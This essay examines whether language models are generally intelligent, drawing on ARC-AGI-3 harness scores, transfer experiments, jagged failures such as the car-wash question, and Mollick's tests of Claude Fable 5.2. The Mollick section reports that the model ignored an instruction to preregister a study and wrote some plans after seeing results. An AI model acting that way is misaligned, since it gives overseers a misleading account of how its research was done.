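He also argues that testing a system on more tasks "does not produce a qualitatively different kind of evaluation". Developers who know the list of tasks can prepare for each one. This directly challenges the breadth argument, because success on a hundred known tasks could come from preparing the system for each task separately.

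#### Learning from the request

How fast a system learns is part of what it can do, because many new tasks come with few examples. A company with a new product might have only 50 customer complaints about it, and a system that needs a million can't help. One reply is that the amount of practice doesn't matter. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues observe that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. They are right about skill at chess, which both masters have already learned, but a system can't learn a new task without enough examples.

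A better reply is that language models learn in two ways. They learn slowly in training, from vast amounts of text, but afterwards they can pick up a task from a description or a few examples in the request, which researchers call in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also report that models can translate between pairs of languages for which they have seen no translations. Suppose a model has read translations between English and each of 49 other languages, but none between any two of those 49. It has seen examples for 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs. If it can still translate Welsh into Thai, it must be combining things it learned separately.

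The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says its size doesn't affect the logical point. The size does matter, however, in explaining how existing models work. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^80 strings, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be a hundred billion billion possible twenty-word requests. No model can store an answer to each, so models must generalise from their training text.

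The dispute is then about how far language models generalise. In 2019, Chollet thought that neural networks resembled his table of similar situations and could handle only small departures from their training data. He allowed that later systems might do more, but said that high scores would prove this only on tasks that were new to both the system and its developers. In-context learning could provide that evidence, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a task was new, because companies rarely publish their training data. Companies also now train models on particular kinds of work, such as mathematics and programming, so the second step of the breadth argument needs more checking than it did in 2023.

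### One model in two harnesses

Chollet designed the ARC benchmarks to test learning while limiting the value of stored knowledge. According to *Continual-ARC* (2026), the tasks require only basic ideas such as counting and objects. In ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series, games are played on a 64-by-64 grid, and players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Later levels combine the rules into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, with 183 levels in total, and another 110 games that the organisers reserve for evaluations and competitions.

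The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many moves that takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that moves made while exploring count as well as those that carry out a plan. For each level, the organisers divide a human baseline number of moves by the number the AI system took, then square the result. If the baseline is 20 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 100 percent and one that takes 40 gets 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over games.

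GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during the test. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also reported a score of 99.9 percent with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context (the text available to it as it works). ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models from different companies.

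Astra could have scored 62.7 percent without failing more than a third of the games. A system that finished every level with about 26 percent more moves than the baseline would get the same score, and one that matched the baseline in some games and got stuck in others could too.

The 37-point gap between the two scores is a problem for the breadth argument, which depends on one trained system handling the whole range of tasks. Changing the harness raised the score without changing the model, so part of the ability seems to belong to the surrounding software. A model that needed special software for each task would be closer to an ordinary computer.

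Whether this is a serious problem depends on what the harness contributes. If engineers studied the games and wrote a method for solving them, the engineers did the work, as programmers do for a computer. If the harness just helps the model keep track of what it has tried, it works more like a notebook, which is useful for any long task. OpenAI's features for managing context sound more like a notebook. Testers could confirm this by using the same harness, unchanged, on long tasks unrelated to games. A calculator would score nothing in either harness, so the model must be supplying most of the ability.

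As with other workarounds, whether the harness should count depends on what the score is for. The standard harness gives the fairer figure for a claim about one trained model, and that figure still shows a model working out the rules of unfamiliar games.

#### How much the games show

ARC Prize keeps some games private so that developers can't train a model on the answers, but a developer could still invent thousands of similar games for practice. Chollet made this complaint about earlier benchmarks that tested systems on new levels of a familiar video game. He thought success on them required only a small departure from the training data, since the new levels came from the same source as the old ones. By his standard, Astra's result would mean much less if OpenAI had trained it on many similar grid games.

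*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry that tests like ARC measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra could learn a card game or a new job as efficiently as it learns grid games.

The score also ignores how long a system calculates before each move, because it counts only moves in the game. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares performance with cost across the ARC benchmarks and finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

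*Continual-ARC* points out that ARC measures learning only within a single session. The paper proposes a long stream of tasks to test whether a system retains a skill until a similar task comes up, and whether the experience helps with related tasks. This gap in ARC is important for language models. A person can normally still play a game days after learning it, but what a model learns from a request usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves notes.

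### Whether training in one skill improves others

If a language model is a bundle of separate skills, improving one should not affect the others, just as upgrading a calculator doesn't improve a translation program. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, suggests that any generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge from one field to another. Unlike factor analysis, an experiment can show whether language models do this.

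In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another attempted the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right (reinforcement learning). They then gave the models four tests in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning, such as programming, planning and graduate-level science, and four of other skills, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The table gives the average score for each group.

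| Tests | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other skills | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model scored higher than before on all twelve tests, so it dominates its earlier self in the terms used for ranking systems. The model trained to imitate solutions gained almost as much in mathematics but lost more than half its score on the other skills.

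Both results count against the view that a language model is a bundle of independent skills. If it were, training it in mathematics should make it neither better nor worse at answering questions about a conversation. The losses are almost as informative as the gains, because they show that the skills depend on some of the same parameters. They don't show that one general ability underlies all the skills, since a model that had improved in such an ability should have improved on every task.

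#### Where the gains came from

Much of the improvement in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7 percent. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6 to only 37.5 for the model that imitated solutions, but to 46.2 for the reinforcement-learning model. One test about conversations accounts for more than half of the reinforcement-learning model's gain on the other skills.

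The low starting scores suggest another explanation. Developers hadn't yet trained the original model to answer questions as a chatbot does, so it may have lost marks for giving answers in the wrong form. Practice at mathematics could have taught it to finish with a clear answer, which would raise its scores elsewhere without adding new ability. A stronger experiment would start with a model that already answers questions well.

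Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't carried their gains over to other fields. The training method was a more consistent predictor of whether gains carried over than the model's size or design. An improvement in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of an improvement elsewhere unless we know how the developers achieved it.

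They suggest that reinforcement learning works better because it changes the model less. One of their measures is how far training shifts the model's internal activity. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for imitation, which fits their explanation. But on the other skills, where the two models' scores differ most, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the model trained by reinforcement learning improved and the one trained by imitation got much worse. A different measure, based on the words the models choose, fits the explanation better.

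### Specialists and generalists

Kelly argues that a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a machine built for it. He says of engineering in general, "You can only have tradeoffs", and compares the do-everything machine to a Swiss army knife.

Chess supports his view, because specialised programs such as Stockfish play better than any person and language models haven't replaced them. Chess has exact rules, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Knowing about cookery or contract law wouldn't help it choose a move, so a specialised program loses nothing by lacking that knowledge.

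By contrast, a single language model now translates, summarises and answers questions, tasks for which developers once built separate programs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention one such program, SYSTRAN, which only translated. Yet translation depends on knowledge of other things. To translate "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" into French, a translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "it", depending on whether the trophy or the suitcase was too big. Grammar alone doesn't settle that, so a system that has learned how objects fit into containers has an advantage over one that has learned only vocabulary and grammar.

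Kelly's rule therefore applies when tasks compete for the same resources and have little in common. Like the similar argument from Goldfeder and colleagues, it fails when learning one task helps with another. It also describes only systems that are already as good as their resources allow, which most are not. The Qwen model improved on all twelve tests because it had started well below what its 14 billion parameters could achieve. The copy that imitated solutions improved in mathematics but got worse elsewhere, so both patterns can occur in the same model.

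A weaker version of Kelly's claim is harder to dispute. For almost any task, developers could probably improve on the best general model by training it further on that task alone. But most of the resulting specialist's skill would come from the general model, whereas engineers build chess programs and calculators without starting from any general system.

Specialists also use less computation. A calculator chip does very little work to multiply two numbers, while a language model performs billions of operations to produce each word. It therefore makes sense for language models to pass arithmetic to a calculator program, as many do. The general system then has the specialist's accuracy at arithmetic, plus the ability to recognise when a problem needs it.

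The breadth argument is that one system can do very many tasks, which would be true even if specialists did each of them better. Kelly's rule is a better objection to the prediction that a single machine will be the best at everything than to this argument.

### A difference of kind or a large difference of degree

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call the gap between narrow and general systems a "meaningful discontinuity" but also write that general intelligence is "continuous". These claims are compatible if the discontinuity is between systems whose designers fixed the list of tasks and systems that accept new ones, while how well a system performs varies continuously.

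Steady progress in arithmetic can look sudden. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to answer a question, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 90 to 98 percent. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3 to 59 to 90 percent. Someone who looks only at whole answers might think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic, although it had been getting better at each digit all along.

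Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general systems, and propose dropping the division into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. The history of computing gives their view some support. A programmable calculator accepts new procedures from its user. Early voice assistants understood many ways of asking for a timer or a song, but handled little outside a list of commands. GPT-2 could attempt tasks its developers hadn't listed, though it usually did them badly. If we line these systems up between an ordinary calculator and a current language model, there is no obvious point where a fixed list of tasks becomes open-ended.

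Human generality has limits too. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through all the towns on a small map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest town it hasn't visited.

Two things can differ in kind even if a series of small steps connects them. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but write that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also grants that generality comes in degrees, but says that people's ability to learn and solve new problems is immensely more general than Deep Blue's.

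The phrase "in kind" adds something only if more of the same improvement wouldn't close the gap. A calculator that could multiply numbers with a million digits would be no closer to sorting the shop's letters. Engineers could add keys for sorting letters and for ten thousand other tasks, but the next task would still need a new key and an engineer to design it. A language model can attempt that task as soon as somebody describes it. In this respect the two machines differ in kind, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about gradual steps doesn't change that.

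The difference is narrower than some defenders of the breadth argument suggest. It lies in who has to work out the method for a new task, and it doesn't determine how many new tasks a language model will do well. It also doesn't mean that language models have goals of their own, which Conner thinks a general intelligence must be able to form. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage he quotes, that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. This dispute is about what a general intelligence needs besides breadth, since an oracle that answers questions on every subject already has a very wide range.

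## Uneven performance and what failures show

A language model can attempt almost any task described in words, but it may do a hard task brilliantly and then fail at one that looks much easier. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, named this pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". Jagged intelligence is therefore hard to predict as well as uneven. A calculator's abilities are more uneven than any language model's, but its failures don't surprise people because they know it only does arithmetic.

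Karpathy contrasted language models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities he described as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood. Some people are exceptions, such as those Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention who have a cognitive or developmental disability but can name the day of the week for any date across several centuries. The contrast also seems to conflict with the factor studies, in which language models' test scores correlated at least as strongly as people's.

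Both can be true, because those correlations only compare models with one another. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in reading clocks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. But if an ordinary adult scores 40 in mathematics and 90 in reading clocks, all three models are far better than the adult at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks.

### Uneven between tasks, unreliable within one

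Real results resemble this example. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an article on Stanford University's survey of AI, contrasts this with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model got 50.1 percent right and people got 90.1 percent. Someone who knows about this weakness can avoid asking a model to read a clock.

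Unreliability within a single kind of task is harder to avoid. A few months after the olympiad, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They answered that he should walk. In February 2026, a version of the question about a car wash spread online. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a social media user who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking. The company Opper then asked 53 models once each, and 42 gave the same advice.

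The same model can get this question right or wrong depending on the text around it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a short set of instructions for reasoning. With only those instructions, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt built for a working product, it answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and in none with another. Any claim about whether Sonnet 4.6 can answer the question therefore has to specify the prompt.

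#### Why the models said to walk

In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Yubo Li and colleagues investigated the mistake by measuring how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" as a model's answer. Six of the seven models they tested gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the car-wash question. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability in all six.

They then varied the distance. Every model's preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Compared with the coffee-shop question, the need for the car moved the answers towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The models therefore gave that need some weight but traded it off against the length of the walk. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would have advised driving at any distance.

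Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions of this kind. In one type, somebody plans to carry water in a slotted spoon, and in another, somebody wants to pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each question includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the plan in only 54.8 percent of cases. Eight models did so in fewer than 30 percent.

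The models often had the knowledge they needed, since they could usually supply the same facts when Wu and colleagues asked about them without the misleading task. In 44 percent of all the questions, GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the plan anyway. These percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that were best at misleading models.

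### A model that solves only hard puzzles

A strange failure in a large language model is hard to trace to its cause because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows exactly what the training data contained. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on data he made himself. He used the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

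Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one for a full stop. A sentence in this language starts with 16 symbols that describe the starting board. Each symbol after that names the tile to slide next, and a full stop shows that the puzzle is solved. He then generated a million random boards, had an ordinary program solve them, and wrote each solution as a sentence. He used these sentences to train a model with the same basic design as ChatGPT to predict the next symbol. To predict it correctly, the model has to choose the next move.

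Before training, the model made random moves, most of them impossible. After training, it solved 99.9 percent of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the moves the teaching program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and Bhatia tested the model on boards it had never seen.

He then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent, so nobody would have spotted the errors from its confidence.

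Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. The easy boards, which a child would start with, were therefore the unfamiliar ones for this model. A test on random boards would not have revealed the problem, because it would have left out the same boards.

Bhatia's model shows how a system can learn a method that works on trillions of boards and still fail on the simplest one. It is a narrow system, so its failure can't show that large language models are narrow too, but the car-wash mistake may have a similar cause. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, models averaged 40 percent on questions with an unstated physical requirement. The paper suggests that they have learned from millions of examples to recommend walking to nearby places. Cases where the traveller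 has to bring a car are rare exceptions.

#### Mitchell's evidence

In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes other ways a high score can hide a weakness. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but its performance fell sharply on later ones. This strongly suggests that the earlier problems, or close copies, were in its training data. In a 2018 study, a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as harmless or malignant with high accuracy. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers beside malignant lesions.

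Both systems scored well for reasons that would not help them with new cases. These examples, and the word problems that models got wrong after researchers added an irrelevant detail, support Mitchell's view that a model's skill at one problem is a poor guide to its skill at similar ones. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But the skin-lesion network was not a general system, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so her examples don't show how common such failures are now.

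### Failures in late 2026

Google DeepMind published a more recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. It put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants, so the test can measure whether a model answers the same kind of question correctly every time.

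On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When they had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, they passed 85.8 percent of the families on average. The weakest model the paper charts passed 18.6 percent by this strict standard, but nearly all when one success in several tries was enough. Of the remaining errors, 73 percent were in reading images. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with questions in text or symbols.

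These results suggest that simple mistakes have become rare in the best models' work with text but not with images. August (2026) also found leading models "shockingly bad" at jigsaw puzzles after several hours of testing in July. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, so this weakness may not last. The latest broad test of trick questions like the car wash is by Wu and colleagues, and the companies behind the two models that did best on it have since released stronger ones.

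Opinions about how often AI fails also depend on which AI people use. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy says that some people judge the technology by a free chatbot or its voice mode, which make silly mistakes, while others use the best paid models for programming and research. He attributes part of the unevenness to how easily developers can check a model's work. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so developers can reward the model automatically when it succeeds. Nobody has as clear a test for good advice or good prose, so models have improved more slowly at those.

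### From an odd failure to a verdict

How easy a task is depends on who or what is doing it. People, for example, fail at sums that any calculator can do. Sceptics often argue that language models must lack general intelligence because they fail at some easy tasks, which the sceptics assume any generally intelligent system could do, but "easy" here means easy for people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this reply by distinguishing familiar intelligence, which works like ours, from strange intelligence. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one subject. They compare this to flight, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. The different kinds of wings can all keep an animal in the air, but they fail in different conditions.

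Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labels images mislabels it, perhaps calling a strawberry a toy poodle. Some researchers concluded that such programs had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. The programs make different mistakes from people because they use a different method.

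People have blind spots too. In one optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that nobody takes this mistake as evidence that people lack general intelligence, though it might seem ridiculous to a creature immune to the illusion.

The comparison with illusions is fair about range, but it leaves out how often the failures matter. Few people lose money by misjudging the two lines, and we can measure them with a ruler if it's important. Adversarial images are rare because somebody has to construct them. But a question about taking a car to a repair shop is an ordinary request, and a model that often failed at ordinary requests would have a narrower useful range than its best results suggest.

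The important facts, then, are how many failures there are and how people found them. Suppose one model answers 99 percent of everyday questions correctly and another answers 60 percent. A tester who tries 500 questions on each is almost certain to find a mistake in both, since even the better model has less than a 1 percent chance of getting all 500 right. A screenshot of one absurd answer is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of model produced it, especially when testers go looking for failures, as Wu and colleagues did. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single success proves as little, so a high score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability either.

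*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a better argument from failure. Its author gave several models of early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.5, simple problems such as a sliding puzzle. He accepts that training could easily have taught them these tasks. But he worries that their other training hadn't prepared them for such simple tasks, and so he doubts that they can handle anything truly new. Because this argument relies on a pattern of failures at unfamiliar tasks, successes at unfamiliar tasks can count against it, such as GPT-6 Astra's success at working out the rules of new games in ARC-AGI-3.

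Hassabis's definition of AGI requires a model to match people at every cognitive task, so one failure can still show that a model doesn't meet it. But one failure doesn't refute the breadth argument.

### Trusting a system that fails unpredictably

Critics have a stronger argument when they say that unpredictable failures make AI hard to trust. Mitchell writes that today's systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't", and that they lack a sense of when to be unsure. Weeraman likewise says it isn't easy to tell when AI systems will fail at something a person can do.

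Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to process 100 claims a day, and it gets three wrong. If the errors occur only among the ten claims with handwritten forms, employees can check those ten and leave the rest to the system. If the errors could be anywhere, they have to check all 100 or accept three wrong decisions a day. The system has the same accuracy in both cases, but it saves much less work in the second.

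Long tasks make the problem worse. If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only 54 percent of the time, unless someone corrects the mistakes along the way.

A language model can be general and still need supervision, whereas a calculator is narrow and trustworthy. Odd failures don't make the model narrow, as some critics infer, but they are often good evidence that people shouldn't rely on it unchecked.

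### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called the leading AI models "Jagged AGI", his term for systems that are both general and unreliable. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he conceded that calculators, too, are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. But he thought AI was clearly different because it could do many kinds of intellectual work, including tasks outside its specific training.

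In November 2026, he used the same term for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. By that standard, he judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

He gave the model several large tasks, each from a short request:

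- It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions, so the model worked out how to control the keys from the code of two existing apps, then wrote six games that worked on the first try.
- It planned a business that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.
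- It rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a page for each of 35 major works.
- It wrote an original research paper on the cost of registering a company. The paper estimates that registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50.

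The remaining gaps were mostly in taste and judgment. Mollick found the first version of the Auden course accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it didn't notice any of them itself. The research paper grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

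These are one informed user's trials, not a controlled study. Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, and no human experts did the same tasks for comparison. He says nobody has fully checked the research paper. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also thinks the model is best for difficult, complex or long tasks but not noticeably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

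The trials are better evidence of the model's range than of its quality. It produced working games, a business plan and a statistical analysis, but a plausible paper can contain errors that only a specialist would find. Mollick writes that the unevenness is no longer about simple errors. The mugs suggest that this is too strong for images, but his examples show why the newer gaps may be harder to manage. Noticing that a study's authors fixed their plans too late takes some expertise, while anyone can see that walking to a car wash is bad advice.

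### Dangerous abilities and possible ceilings

If abilities develop unevenly, a system could become dangerous before it matches people overall. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made this point in February 2026 when presenting the International AI Safety Report at a summit in India. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio thinks there may be no single "AGI moment" to watch for. Future systems may be very weak in some ways and still "dangerous in the wrong hands", so he wants scientists to evaluate particular capabilities and risks.

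The safety report uses computer security as its example. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Being unable to read a clock would not make such an agent less useful to a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network. Some harmful projects require many skills, and a weakness in one of them could stop an AI working alone. That weakness would offer less protection if the AI worked with a person who could supply the missing skill.

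The economics writer Noah Smith suggests a different reason for AI's uneven abilities in his newsletter, Noahpinion: some tasks may have a ceiling close to the level people have already reached. He expects AI to become better than the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but thinks it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. He cites a similar argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think chance limits how well anyone can forecast events such as elections.

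A machine might look superhuman at some tasks and merely human at others because some tasks limit how well anyone can do. Suppose the favourite in a certain kind of election has an 80 percent chance of winning, given everything anyone could know beforehand. No forecaster, however intelligent, can then pick the winner more than 80 percent of the time in the long run. If experts already manage 78 percent, a machine can beat them by only two percentage points, even if it is far ahead of them in mathematics. Such a limit can't explain why models do worse than people at reading clocks, since people have shown that a much higher score is possible.

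Smith presents the ceiling as a possibility and doubts that it applies everywhere. Some parts of nature may follow patterns that are too complicated for any person to grasp but that AI could still learn and use, as it has learned to produce fluent language without anyone first working out all the rules. He also argues that machines could transform the economy without being much smarter than an individual. If an AI system did a job as well as a company's best analyst, the company could run thousands of copies of it at once.
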